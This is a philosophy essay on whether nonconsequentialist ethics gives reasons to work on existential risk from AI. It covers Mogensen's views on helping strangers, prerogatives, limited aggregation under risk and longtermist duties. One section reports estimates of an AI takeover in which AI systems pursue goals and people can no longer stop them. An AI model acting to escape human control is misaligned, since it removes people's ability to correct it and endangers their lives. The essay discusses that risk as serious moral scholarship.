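# Nonconsequentialist reasons to work on existential risk from AI

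## Mogensen's 2022 interview and the duty to help strangers

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) poses one, because people may build systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. The usual moral case for working on that risk is that a vast number of people may live in the future if humanity survives, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction has an enormous expected benefit.

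This reasoning suits consequentialists, who hold that an act is right only if it suitably promotes good outcomes. Utilitarianism, which counts total welfare, is the best-known version. Nonconsequentialists, or deontologists, hold that whether an act is right also depends on other things, such as rights, promises and special relationships. They typically accept side constraints, which are limits on what one may do to others even to bring about a better outcome. Many also accept prerogatives, which are permissions to give one's own life and interests more weight than an impartial view would. What reason does a nonconsequentialist have to work on existential risk from AI?

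The philosopher Andreas Mogensen supplied a good part of an answer in episode 137 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, released on 8 September 2022. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good, and is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which ways of helping others achieve the most. Mogensen was then a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, and he leans towards deontology in a field full of consequentialists. He and the host, Robert Wiblin, talked mainly about helping strangers. Mogensen did not discuss AI risk, so anything the interview implies about it has to be inferred. He also endorsed no argument from virtue; he had once considered describing effective altruism as a form of virtue ethics, but was not sure that the idea worked.

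### Why Mogensen rejects consequentialism

Mogensen's main reason for thinking that consequentialism permits too much is a thought experiment he credits to Judith Thomson. Five people are dying of organ failure, and someone could save them by killing a healthy young man and giving them his organs. The only bad effects of the killing would be the young man's death and the grief of those who love him, and without it the five and their families would suffer the same kinds of loss. Utilitarianism implies that the killing is right, but intuitively it is wrong because it infringes the young man's rights. Mogensen takes that intuition at face value.

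Mogensen compares intuitions about made-up cases with more general principles and looks for a coherent fit, and he admits that this often leaves a lot of uncertainty. Consequentialists can also reply that a real surgeon who did this would frighten patients away from hospitals, so they can condemn the real act while approving the imaginary one. Mogensen accepts that consequentialists and nonconsequentialists mostly agree in practice. They still disagree about the principle, but it concerns harming people and leaves open how much anyone must do to help them.

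Mogensen's view on helping draws little on Immanuel Kant, the best-known deontologist. Kant held that an act is right only if one can will its maxim, roughly the policy behind it, as a universal law. Mogensen, using a point from Derek Parfit, notes that on some natural readings this rules out trying to be a more generous donor than average, because not everyone can be above average.

Mogensen prefers the pluralism of W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued that there is no reason to expect every right act to be right for the same reason. He thought that one may break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident, which a consequentialist would explain by the greater good that results. But he also said without hesitation that if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would produce exactly equal amounts of good, one should keep the promise. If only outcomes counted,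 neither choice would be better than the other.

Ross called a consideration of this kind a *prima facie* duty. It counts towards an act's being one's duty, but a weightier consideration can defeat it. He listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, self-improvement and beneficence, which is helping others, including strangers, for their own sake. He also listed a duty not to injure others, which he thought more binding than beneficence. He offered no formula for weighing these duties and thought that one has to study the situation and form an opinion about which is more pressing.

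According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross understood beneficence as a duty to maximise the general good, though promises, debts and the duty not to harm usually outweigh it. Thomas Hurka writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* that Ross's theory therefore requires people to produce the most good they can when no such duty conflicts. On that theory, a person who could do the most good by working on AI risk seems to have a duty to do it if it would break no promise and harm nobody. A pluralist who finds this excessive needs to add a prerogative to do less than the most good, because Ross's list of duties doesn't include one.

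### The argument about helping strangers

Wiblin and Harris (2022) introduce *Andreas Mogensen on whether effective altruism is just for consequentialists* by suggesting that, in a world with so much preventable suffering, a simple principle of beneficence is "probably the only premise one needs to grant" to find effective altruism morally important. The argument in the interview needs slightly more than this premise.

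The interview's argument starts from the point that nonconsequentialists have to deny only that promoting the good is the *sole* source of moral reasons. They can still think that the duty to help others is very strong.

The positive case comes from Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning and can save the child by wading in, which would only muddy their clothes. Obviously they must do so. Singer explains this with a principle that he then applies to famine relief: people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. None of the premises is utilitarian. The principle requires people to prevent bad things, which is less than maximising the good, and it makes an exception for anyone who could help only by doing something wrong in itself. Mogensen says this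 article and a later book by Peter Unger convinced him.

Hurka's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes differences between the pond case and famine relief that leave the argument open to attack. The child is close by, while the famine victims are far away. The rescuer can see who needs saving, but a donor knows only that someone will benefit. Nobody else can reach the child, but many others can give to charity. Singer and Unger think none of these differences matters morally. Other philosophers think the pond case involves a separate, stronger duty of rescue, and they have a rather good argument for it. If rescue were ordinary beneficence, someone passing the pond on the way to make an urgent donation that would save two lives ought to walk on and leave the child to drown, and many people think that would be wrong.

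Work on AI risk looks more like the donation than like rescuing the child in the pond. Nobody can identify the particular people who will survive because of it, and plenty of others could do the work. Physical distance is not a relevant difference, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill people nearby too. Singer's argument therefore gives less reason to work on AI risk to anyone who thinks the pond shows only a duty of immediate rescue. They will still have a general duty of beneficence, but they will need some other way of deciding how strong it is.

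A duty to help strangers does not by itself imply a duty to help more of them rather than fewer, and John Taurek denied that we have this second duty. He thought that someone who must choose between saving five people and saving one other should flip a coin, because that gives each person an equal chance. Mogensen regards this as a minority view. Most nonconsequentialists would save the five, provided that everyone stands to lose about the same.

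Many nonconsequentialists disagree with utilitarians when the losses differ a lot in size. Utilitarianism implies that giving enough people a lick of a lollipop can outweigh saving one person from an early death, but these nonconsequentialists think no number of licks could. Mogensen finds it hard to think of a real charity recommendation that depends on this disagreement. The organisations recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, greatly benefit each person they help. Each person killed in an AI catastrophe would also lose a great deal. The difficulty is that one person's work on AI risk may change anyone's chance of survival only slightly.

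Together, these points give a nonconsequentialist a principled reason to ask which ways of helping do the most good. Mogensen still would not endorse "do as much good as possible" without qualification, because rights and family ties can limit the pursuit of the good. Deontologists seem to study the question less than consequentialists do, but he doubts that the gap is as large as it looks. Adam Swift and Alex Voorhoeve, who he believes reject consequentialism, joined the giving movement early. The classical utilitarians Bentham and Mill never inquired at length into which causes to put first, although their theory gave them good reason to. Deontologists may also feel that they add more by studying the considerations that consequentialists miss.

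Mogensen's interest in longtermism, the view that the best acts are largely those with the best effects on the far future, has the same source. If promoting the good is one important kind of moral reason, it is worth knowing which acts do the most good. But he describes himself as more sceptical than others in effective altruism that people have a duty to act on longtermism.

### From a tenth of income to a career

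Mogensen's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is the Giving What We Can pledge, which he took in 2010. People who take it promise to give 10% of their income to the charities they think best. With William MacAskill and Toby Ord, he later wrote *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), which defends a "very weak principle of sacrifice": most middle-class people in affluent countries ought to use at least a tenth of their income to improve the lives of others effectively. Singer would have them give away almost all of their income. The chapter argues that giving a tenth costs so little that the principle is not too demanding.

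Mogensen expects virtually all other nonconsequentialists to praise the pledge and quite a lot of them to regard giving at that level as obligatory, though this is his impression and he cites no survey. People also praise giving more readily than they agree that it is a duty. In *Some thoughts on charitable donations*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2025) called it "truly admirable" to give 10% or more consistently, partly because most people don't. People talk this way about generosity, but rarely about meeting an obligation.

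A career is more to ask for than a tenth of someone's income. A working life is roughly 80,000 hours, hence the name of the organization 80,000 Hours. A tenth of that is about four years of full-time work, whereas someone who moves permanently into AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) commits all of it. Nearly everyone has to work at something, though, so the actual sacrifice is the difference between the new career and the one the person would otherwise have had. A programmer may lose nothing by switching, or even gain, while a cellist may give up most of what she cares about. Amy Berg (2024) treats 10% of earnings as the benchmark for effective altruists and leaves career choice as an open question, which seems right if the only arguments available are about giving.

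Prerogatives are the natural way to think about the cellist. Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may weigh their own good more heavily than anyone else's, up to some multiple. If the multiple is ten, she may refuse to give up one unit of her own good to provide ten for others, but not to provide eleven. Hurka points out that a fixed multiple gives little protection against repeated demands. If every month of AI safety work did eleven times as much good for others as she gave up, the same would be true of the whole career, and she would never be permitted to stop. One remedy is to let the multiple grow as her sacrifices add up.

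Some philosophers go further and defend a permission to decide the main course of one's own life. That permission would let her turn down a career that would do a little more good, even if taking it involved no sacrifice in the ordinary sense. How far the permission extends is less clear. If it has limited weight, it would no longer justify choosing to play once her work on AI would do enormously more good. Much then depends on how much one extra person can achieve, which we can't work out from moral theory.

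An older objection, from Bernard Williams, is about integrity. Williams imagined George, a chemist with strong moral objections to chemical and biological weapons, who is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and the work will go faster. Williams thought it absurd to require George to set his commitments aside and accept. As Hurka observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the example mixes two complaints, because George surely thinks that taking the job would be *wrong*, not merely that he may decline it.

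George's problem arises in much the same form with AI. Someone who thinks the race to build powerful AI is reckless may be offered a job at one of the companies in it, and told that somebody less careful would otherwise take the job. A consequentialist would ask only whether accepting would lower the risk. A nonconsequentialist may think that it would and still think that nobody should take part in a reckless project, so a reason to work on AI risk is not necessarily a reason to take every job that reduces it.

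Mogensen reads Williams's "integrity" as close to authenticity, or living by one's deepest principles and aims. He pairs the objection with Susan Wolf's paper "Moral Saints", which argues, as he summarises it, that a life governed overwhelmingly by moral concern is not attractive. For example, someone who always tried to be as good as possible could not have a wry or cynical sense of humour. Both points are about how to live, where morality is one consideration among several, and neither shows that devoting oneself to others is morally wrong.

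His first reply is that these worries count against a full-blown utilitarianism, which requires people always to bring about the impartially best outcome, but that it is very hard to see how a well-off person loses their integrity by giving away a tenth of their income. That seems correct, but the reply works because a tenth is so little, so it doesn't help much with careers. His second reply is more radical. He doubts that authenticity is a sound ideal, and has argued in the *European Journal of Philosophy* that people have no deep or central self that they ought to express in how they live.

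This second reply does apply to careers, but it removes only one of the grounds for a prerogative. Most people would think a morality too demanding if it never let them relax, even though an evening of television doesn't express anyone's deepest self. Similarly, the cellist can say that she wants to play and that it is her life, without claiming that music expresses who she really is. Wiblin says that 80,000 Hours encourages people not to make huge sacrifices when they choose a career, partly for practical reasons and partly because morality may not require it.

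### A "half-hearted nonconsequentialist"

Some of Mogensen's colleagues question whether he is truly a deontologist, and he can see why. He thinks promoting the good matters a lot, and that asking what would promote it gives a large part of the answer to how people should live. The constraints on killing and harming that separate him from utilitarians make little practical difference in his life. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests this may make him a "half-hearted nonconsequentialist".

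The label matters mainly because it affects how many people his argument can reach. Some nonconsequentialists deny that "this would promote the good" is a moral reason. Others hold the closely related view that the good is not an independent source of reasons that could be weighed against rights, or against the need to justify one's conduct to others in terms that no reasonable person could reject. Neither group will accept Mogensen's starting point or be moved as he is by the total value of humanity's survival.

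Nonconsequentialists can still appeal to the example of a child drowning in a pond. The child has a claim to help, whatever anyone thinks about the goodness of outcomes, and so, presumably, does each living person whom an AI catastrophe would kill. But nonconsequentialists would need to explain how strong such a claim is when the help barely changes that person's chances of survival.

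## What is owed to living people when each has a small chance of being helped

The simplest reason to work on AI risk is that an AI catastrophe might soon kill people who are already alive. A duty to protect those people depends on how soon a catastrophe might come and how much anyone can do about it, but not on whether it is good to create future people.

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimated the risk of an AI takeover, by which he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that even a takeover that killed nobody would end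 human self-determination. He put the chance of a takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He gave a higher chance, one in three, that without a slowdown there will be AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), though an AI system with that power might not use it.

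Other researchers expect slower change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, fewer of the people now alive are likely to die in an AI catastrophe. But a later catastrophe could still kill some of them, since a child born in 2026 could easily be alive in 2100. Slower change wouldn't remove the risk either. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, treated alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, as unsolved, and wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

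The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns explains what is wrong with human extinction by its effects on living people. She is a contractualist, which means roughly that she thinks an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two because an objection has to come from a person, and in her view people who never exist cannot object.

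On Finneron-Burns's contractualist account, an extinction that harmed and distressed nobody would wrong nobody. Other philosophers think contractualism leaves room for claims by possible people, but both sides can agree that living people could reasonably object to an AI catastrophe that would kill them. However, contractualists compare people's claims one by one and don't simply add them up, so it matters how strong each person's claim is.

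### Limited aggregation and large numbers

T. M. Scanlon, a leading contractualist, imagined an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on a man, Jones, and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting the broadcast and spoiling the match for everyone watching. Many people think we ought to rescue Jones no matter how many viewers there are.

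Many nonconsequentialists who agree about Jones would still save five lives rather than one. They accept limited aggregation, on which one may add up claims only if each is strong enough compared with the claim on the other side. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, explains "strong enough" with a test from Alex Voorhoeve. Suppose Xavier will die without help. If Yolanda could save him by putting up with a headache, she would have to do so, which makes her claim to avoid the headache irrelevant to his claim to live. The same is true of anyone else with a headache, so no number of such claims can outweigh his. But Yolanda wouldn't have to give up her legs to save Xavier, so her claim to keep them is relevant, and if enough people would otherwise lose their legs, one should help them and let him die.

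Wiblin said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he doesn't share the intuition about Jones. He suspects that people picture one viewer and one man in agony, and that raising the number of viewers to 500 million barely changes what they imagine. He calculates that 500 million people watching for two hours spend more than 1,400 lifetimes on the match. He also thinks people are bad at telling small probabilities apart, which matters for AI risk.

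Mogensen replied that if people could picture only one person at a time, they would see no reason to save five lives rather than one, yet they do. He also discussed an experiment that other philosophers cite as evidence that people can't grasp large numbers. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much their households would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. But each group saw only one number, and Mogensen said that people don't ignore scale in this way when they compare the options side by side, as they do in the case of Jones and the viewers. He concluded that the evidence so far doesn't discredit the intuition, though better experiments might.

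Wiblin's other objection is stronger. People die building stadiums and travelling to matches, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes it wrong to hold a World Cup. If no amount of entertainment can outweigh one person's agony, it is hard to see how entertainment could outweigh those deaths.

Mogensen answered with an idea from Johann Frick, who discounts each person's claim by the probability that this person will suffer the harm. Jones will certainly suffer, so his claim keeps its full strength. A building worker has only a small chance of dying, and so has a weak claim against building the stadium, even if it is almost certain that some worker will die. Frick's view also permits adding fluoride to drinking water, which protects many people's teeth and very rarely kills someone. Lazar similarly thinks it would be absurd to treat the tiny chance of killing someone on a drive to the shops as if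 the death were certain. But if small risks give people only weak claims, so do small reductions in risk, and most people working on AI can hope for only a small reduction.

### A worked example

Suppose a project cuts the chance that all 8 billion people die in an AI catastrophe by one in a million, and the same money could instead save one identified person from certain death.

Someone who aggregates fully would find the project a much better choice because it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which is one millionth of 8 billion.

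Someone who accepts limited aggregation must decide how to measure claims under risk. On an *ex ante* view, a person's claim depends on how much the project improves their chances before anyone knows the outcome. Each of the 8 billion gains a one-in-a-million chance of survival, while the identified person gains near certainty. By Voorhoeve's test, the 8 billion small claims count only if someone could permissibly refuse to run a one-in-a-million risk of death to save a stranger's life.

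Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, thinks that nobody could justifiably refuse to bear a very small risk to save someone else's life. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road. To reach her, he must accept a very small risk that a car will kill him, and it would be wrong not to cross. If Curran is right, none of the 8 billion claims is relevant, and one has to save the identified person.

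On an *ex post* view, claims depend on what happens to people in each possible outcome, whoever those people turn out to be. Curran describes a group of five, exactly one of whom will develop a fatal disease without a vaccine. On an *ex ante* view, each of the five has a claim based on a one-in-five risk, while on an *ex post* view "the person who would die" has a full-strength claim, even though nobody yet knows who that is.

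That doesn't help the AI project. The project has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people and otherwise saves nobody, so there is no outcome in which it saves 8,000. Each person's claim is still worth only a millionth of a claim to be saved for certain, so the project loses again. It would win if one added up the 8 billion claims before discounting them, but that is the full aggregation that this view rules out.

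In a comparable vaccine case, each of the 8 billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a disease, independently of everyone else, and the vaccine removes that risk. The expected number of lives saved is again 8,000, but the number of deaths without the vaccine has a standard deviation of only about 89, so it would almost certainly fall between 7,700 and 8,300. Ex post, thousands of people have almost undiscounted claims to the vaccine, and these easily outweigh the one person's claim. Ex ante, each person still gains one chance in a million. The ex ante view therefore treats the two cases alike and rejects both the vaccine and the AI project, whereas the ex post view rejects only the AI project.

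### Whether Curran's argument applies to the living

In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill the 100 million people in one country. This saves 50 lives in expectation, but Curran argues that if Arthur funds either, it has to be the treatment. Arthur couldn't justify choosing the research to the patients by saying that other people will die if he helps them, because almost certainly nobody else would die.

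She argues against longtermism and concludes that future people typically have very weak claims on us to work on catastrophic risk, whether one measures their claims ex ante or ex post. But she attributes this weakness to how little anyone can change their chances, not to their being in the future. Her argument therefore also applies to living people, such as those in Arthur's example, at least when the change in each person's chances is as small as it is for Arthur.

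If Christiano is even roughly right, a government that slowed AI development might cut everyone's risk of dying by a percentage point, much more than one researcher could. Plausibly, a person is allowed to refuse a one-in-100 risk of death even when taking it would save a stranger. If so, claims of that size are relevant, and 8 billion of them would add up to an enormous total. Limited aggregation could therefore support the government's policy but not one researcher's project.

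This is awkward, because the policy may be made up of many small projects. Ten thousand projects that each cut the risk by one in a million would together cut it by one percentage point, if their effects add up. Limited aggregation implies that saving one identified life takes priority over any single project, but it may well favor all ten thousand projects over saving ten thousand identified lives. It's hard to believe that the right choice depends on how one groups the decisions.

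The alternative also matters. Arthur has ten dying patients, but a programmer choosing between AI safety and a job in advertising probably doesn't. If nobody has a strong claim on her time, she is mainly weighing the weak claims of 8 billion people against her own interests and the trivial benefits of better advertisements, and limited aggregation gives her no reason to choose advertising.

The comparison is harder if she would otherwise work on malaria. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares AI alignment with handing out mosquito nets. Malaria is nearly certain to affect living people soon, while AI may never harm them. Moreno explores a view that never adds up different people's claims, even when they stand to lose the same amount, and instead favours whoever has the strongest individual claim. Moreno concludes that this view probably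 favours helping people in the near or medium term. A net improves a particular child's chances by far more than one in a million, though it isn't certain to save that child.

Moreno also describes a way to justify saving the greater number without adding up different people's claims. People who don't yet know which group they will be in may all agree in advance to a policy of saving the larger group, since this gives each of them the best chance of being saved. Moreno denies that this works across generations, because people alive today know they would lose out.

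The argument from each person's chances seems to have some force when applied to living people. Before anyone knows who will need rescuing, the AI project improves each person's chance of survival by one in a million. Money set aside to save one random person out of 8 billion improves it by one in 8 billion, so the project improves everyone's chance 8,000 times as much. But real people know a lot about the risks they face, and parents in a malarial region could reasonably insist on bed nets instead.

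### How seriously to take the objection

Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, thinks nobody should take seriously the view that saving an identified life always comes before reducing tiny risks to others. On this view, we would have to save one patient rather than vaccinate a population, even if vaccination would save millions, or trillions, of lives. He finds it plausible that an identified life has *some* priority over a statistical one, but not that this priority is absolute.

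This is a strong objection to the ex ante version of limited aggregation. It has less force against the ex post version, which can recommend vaccination whenever a large number of deaths is almost certain. But the ex post version also has an implausible result, which Curran acknowledges. It would very plausibly count against much of what people now do about natural disasters. A flood defence may well never be needed, and if it is, it may save a whole town at once, so the townspeople's claims to it have the same structure as people's claims to protection from AI risk.

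Curran doesn't treat this as a decisive refutation. She still thinks a plausible theory must forbid letting one man die to spare any number of train passengers a delay. She also thinks it must at least permit work on catastrophic risks, and she suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently do both.

Mogensen has become less confident too. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said he once thought limited aggregation could be made to give plausible answers under risk, until a conversation with the philosopher Joe Horton persuaded him that this was very difficult. He still feels the intuition about Jones strongly, but isn't sure he accepts the view behind it.

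One response is to keep limited aggregation for harms of very different kinds, such as headaches and deaths, but let any chance of death count against any other. Curran finds this implausible because of cases like Harry's, and it does imply that enough tiny risks of death could outweigh one certain death. But that seems easier to accept than a moral view on which people should neglect flood defences, and it would allow 8 billion small claims to protection from AI to add up.

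### Caring more about nearer generations

Nonconsequentialists also tend to think that people should care more about those close to them. Mogensen examines whether this could justify giving less weight to later generations. The argument relies on relationships rather than on time alone, which most philosophers who have considered the question think is an indefensible reason to care less about people. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, summarises it as the claim that the global community has a stronger duty to care for its closer kin than for its more distant descendants.

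Lloyd defends a more radical view, that the duty to save people is stronger when they are nearer in time, whatever their relationship to the rescuer. He imagines someone who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he asked would save the 5,000. Mogensen's argument supports that choice only if the 5,000 are also the rescuer's closer kin.

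Economists usually discount future welfare at a constant exponential rate, and Mogensen doubts that partiality can justify so extreme a discount. At 1% a year, one death today counts for as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now, or about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Family and community ties do weaken over the generations, but partiality is extra concern on top of what people owe to any stranger, and that ordinary concern should remain after the extra concern has faded. Lloyd also thinks that, on any plausible discount, the weight given to future welfare has to level off above zero.

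Partiality gives more weight to reasons that concern people alive now and their children and grandchildren, though it still leaves room for some concern about the distant future. A mother who works on AI risk partly to protect her own child has a reason that most nonconsequentialists would recognise, and that reason doesn't depend on counting future lives. But it is weak if her work improves the child's chances by only one in a million, and she could probably do more for the child by spending some of that time at home.

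## Whether the value of future lives creates a duty

Longtermists think the claims of living people are only a small part of the case for working on AI risk. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with 10 billion people in each century. That gives 100 trillion future people in expectation. If £1 billion of grants could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that ruins humanity's future by 0.001 percentage points, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The best short-term charities save about four lives for the same money.

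Figures like these support axiological longtermism, the claim that in many decisions the best option is the one with the best expected effects on the far future. Mogensen illustrates this by saying that we could often ignore everything that happens before the year 2312 when ranking our options. Deontic longtermism is the further claim that, in many decisions, one *ought* to choose that option. A nonconsequentialist can accept that an option is best and still deny that anyone has to take it, because it might violate someone's rights or require too great a sacrifice from the person choosing.

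### The Stakes Principle

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill tried to close this gap with what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, when enough value is at stake, constraints and prerogatives become insignificant, and one ought to do what is best. This fits a natural view of moral reasons, in which rights and loyalties have some weight but enough good will always outweigh them.

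Mogensen thinks the principle is false, and his first counterexample is Jones, the man trapped in the transmitter room. He assumes that watching football is good and that goodness has the Archimedean property, meaning that enough units of any good are worth more than one unit of any other. With enough viewers, then, the uninterrupted broadcast is the better outcome, and adding more can make it better by any amount. Many people would still rescue Jones. The argument requires only that rescuing him is permissible, however many people are watching.

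The case sets duty against value only if rescuing Jones can be the worse outcome. Mogensen uses a spectrum argument to show that it can be. Preventing slightly milder pain for a much larger group seems better than preventing Jones's pain. Preventing still milder pain for an even larger group seems better again, and so on, until the harm is only missing part of a match. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then sparing enough viewers is better than rescuing Jones.

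The same steps appear to show that one *ought* to leave Jones where he is. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by denying that "ought to do this rather than that" is transitive, using an example from Frances Kamm and Johann Frick. A train is heading for five people. One ought to divert it towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five. One ought to let it kill the five rather than push that one person into its path, which would stop the train but leave the person pushed with a life barely worth living. But it is false that one ought to divert the train rather than push the person, because pushing is better for that person and worse for nobody.

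The train case shows that a chain of "oughts" can fail, but it doesn't show that the chain from Jones to the viewers does. That conclusion still depends on the intuition about Jones, which Wiblin doesn't share. In any case, Mogensen doesn't think the dispute about longtermism depends on trivial benefits. His main argument is about people who don't exist yet.

### Hiroko's choices

Greaves and MacAskill wanted to persuade people who deny that extra happy lives make the world better, so they focused on raising the average welfare of future people while leaving their number about the same. This approach faces the non-identity problem, the puzzle that a choice can lead to worse lives and yet be worse for no one, because it also changes who is born. A policy that makes life better in a thousand years will also change who is alive then. The people who enjoy those better lives won't be better off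 because of the policy, since they wouldn't have existed without it.

Mogensen imagines a woman, Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. He assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare, and invites readers who disagree to substitute something that does. Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better but doubts that she has a duty to.

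He compares this with two other choices. If Hiroko could have only a blind child or no child, it seems permissible for her to have the child. If she could have only a sighted child or no child, it seems permissible for her to have none. But if she may choose a blind child over no child, and no child over a sighted child, it is hard to see why she may not choose a blind child over a sighted one.

This doesn't prove that she may have the blind child instead of waiting, because permissions aren't always transitive either. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says she must wait, and Mogensen thinks the obvious explanations fail. One is that she can wait and still become a mother, whereas forbidding her to have a blind child when she could have no other would deprive her of motherhood. We can remove that difference by supposing that she would be equally happy without children. Another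 is that having a sighted child makes the outcome better. But that is plausibly also true when the alternative is having no child, and in that case she may choose not to have one.

Elizabeth Harman argues that conceiving the blind child harms that child, and that Hiroko could provide the same benefits without the harm by waiting. Mogensen replies that a doctor who can save only one of two patients needn't pick the one who would recover without pain. The comparison is imperfect because both patients already exist and have a claim on the doctor, while no child has a claim to be conceived.

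Southan's *Summary* of the paper retells the story with a mildly happy child and a gloriously happy one. This version is closer to what longtermists hope to achieve, because future people will probably be richer and healthier than people today. The intuition that Hiroko must wait is weaker in it. As Mogensen observes, people who think she should avoid having a blind child don't usually think she should wait for a child with better-than-normal senses.

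Mogensen extends the case from one life to many by supposing that Hiroko faces the same choice repeatedly. If she may conceive without waiting once, she may presumably do so every time, and may resolve in advance to do so. The value lost by never waiting grows with the number of repetitions, so it can be arbitrarily large without creating a duty to wait.

This step is less secure than the rest. It is permissible for a man to skip phoning his mother on any particular day, but not to resolve never to phone her. The mother grows lonelier with each missed call, so Mogensen's condition that the choice stays the same in all relevant respects excludes this example. But believers in the Stakes Principle think the total value at stake is relevant, so they can deny that a plan covering a trillion births is like a choice about one. They would then have to accept the odd but not absurd conclusion that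 Hiroko has a duty regarding the whole series but not regarding any single birth.

### Reasons that justify without requiring

To explain how so much value could fail to create a duty, Mogensen draws on Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's requiring strength and its justifying strength. Requiring strength is the power to make an act obligatory by making the alternatives wrong, while justifying strength is the power to make an otherwise wrong act permissible.

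Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch. She may break the promise to try to save a stranger's life at great risk to herself. She may also stay at home playing video games rather than take that risk. But she may not break the promise just to play video games. Her reason to attempt the rescue therefore has enough justifying strength to permit breaking the promise, but not enough requiring strength to oblige her to give up the games.

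Some reasons may have no requiring strength. Self-interest can excuse a person from helping others, but people don't usually act immorally just by neglecting their own interests. According to what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, good future lives provide reasons of this kind, which can justify an act but not require it, in proportion to how good the lives are. The view explains why a couple needn't conceive a child who would be happy, and why they may do so even if the child will burden them, their other children or the environment.

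The Non-Requiring View+ adds that if a couple know their child's life would be full of suffering, that fact can require them not to conceive.

An asymmetry of this kind can seem to imply that humanity should die out. Some future people will certainly have terrible lives, and if happy lives could not make up for them, people would have a duty to stop having children. On the Non-Requiring View+, happy lives can justify allowing miserable ones, even though different people live them, so it is permissible for humanity to continue. Jeff McMahan had considered a similar view on which the good things in a life cancel only the bad things in the same life, and Mogensen points out that this makes humanity's survival much harder to justify.

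The paper's argument against deontic longtermism is about raising the average welfare of future people, so it gives no reason to doubt duties to prevent the deaths of people already alive. An AI catastrophe would make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the non-identity problem doesn't affect their claims.

If humanity survives, many people will have good lives that they would not otherwise have had. The Non-Requiring View seems to imply that those lives would permit a programmer to make her career in AI safety but wouldn't require her to, although Mogensen doesn't apply the view to AI.

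This permission could matter when she has a conflicting duty, such as a promise to join a friend's company. It might also release Arthur, Curran's philanthropist, from having to pay to treat ten dying patients. But Southan notes that people who ignore the far future can't use it as an excuse for neglecting their duties to people alive now.

If justifying strength keeps growing with the number of good lives, trillions of them might justify killing as well as promise-breaking, which would be a problem for anyone who believes in side constraints. To avoid this, nonconsequentialists would need to add that future lives can justify failing to help people but not harming them.

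The Non-Requiring View+ also seems to support a duty in AI scenarios that lead to a future full of miserable lives. Greaves and colleagues argue that even people who see no value in creating happy lives should care which values AI systems have, because these systems may make important decisions and may last indefinitely, since their code can be copied. On Mogensen's view, that creates a duty if the systems would make future lives not worth living, but not if they would only make good lives less good.

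### Replies from defenders of a duty

Greaves and MacAskill also defend a narrower principle, which applies only when acting would violate no serious side constraint and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Greaves and colleagues illustrate it with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a pond for her football. Her joy might outweigh the damage to his clothes, but he has no duty to wade in. If she is drowning, he does, because the benefit is far greater and the damage to his clothes is the same. They think longtermist work is more like saving the child than fetching the ball.

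This version no longer implies that one should kill for the sake of the future, but it doesn't avoid Mogensen's counterexamples. Leaving Jones in the transmitter room is a failure to help, which ordinary side constraints don't forbid, and rescuing him needn't require any sacrifice from the rescuer. Hiroko would be equally happy whatever she chose, and waiting wouldn't violate anyone's rights. The narrower principle therefore still implies that Jones must suffer if enough people are watching, and that Hiroko must wait if she faces enough births. The drowning child example can't settle the matter, because saving her is both much better overall and better for her.

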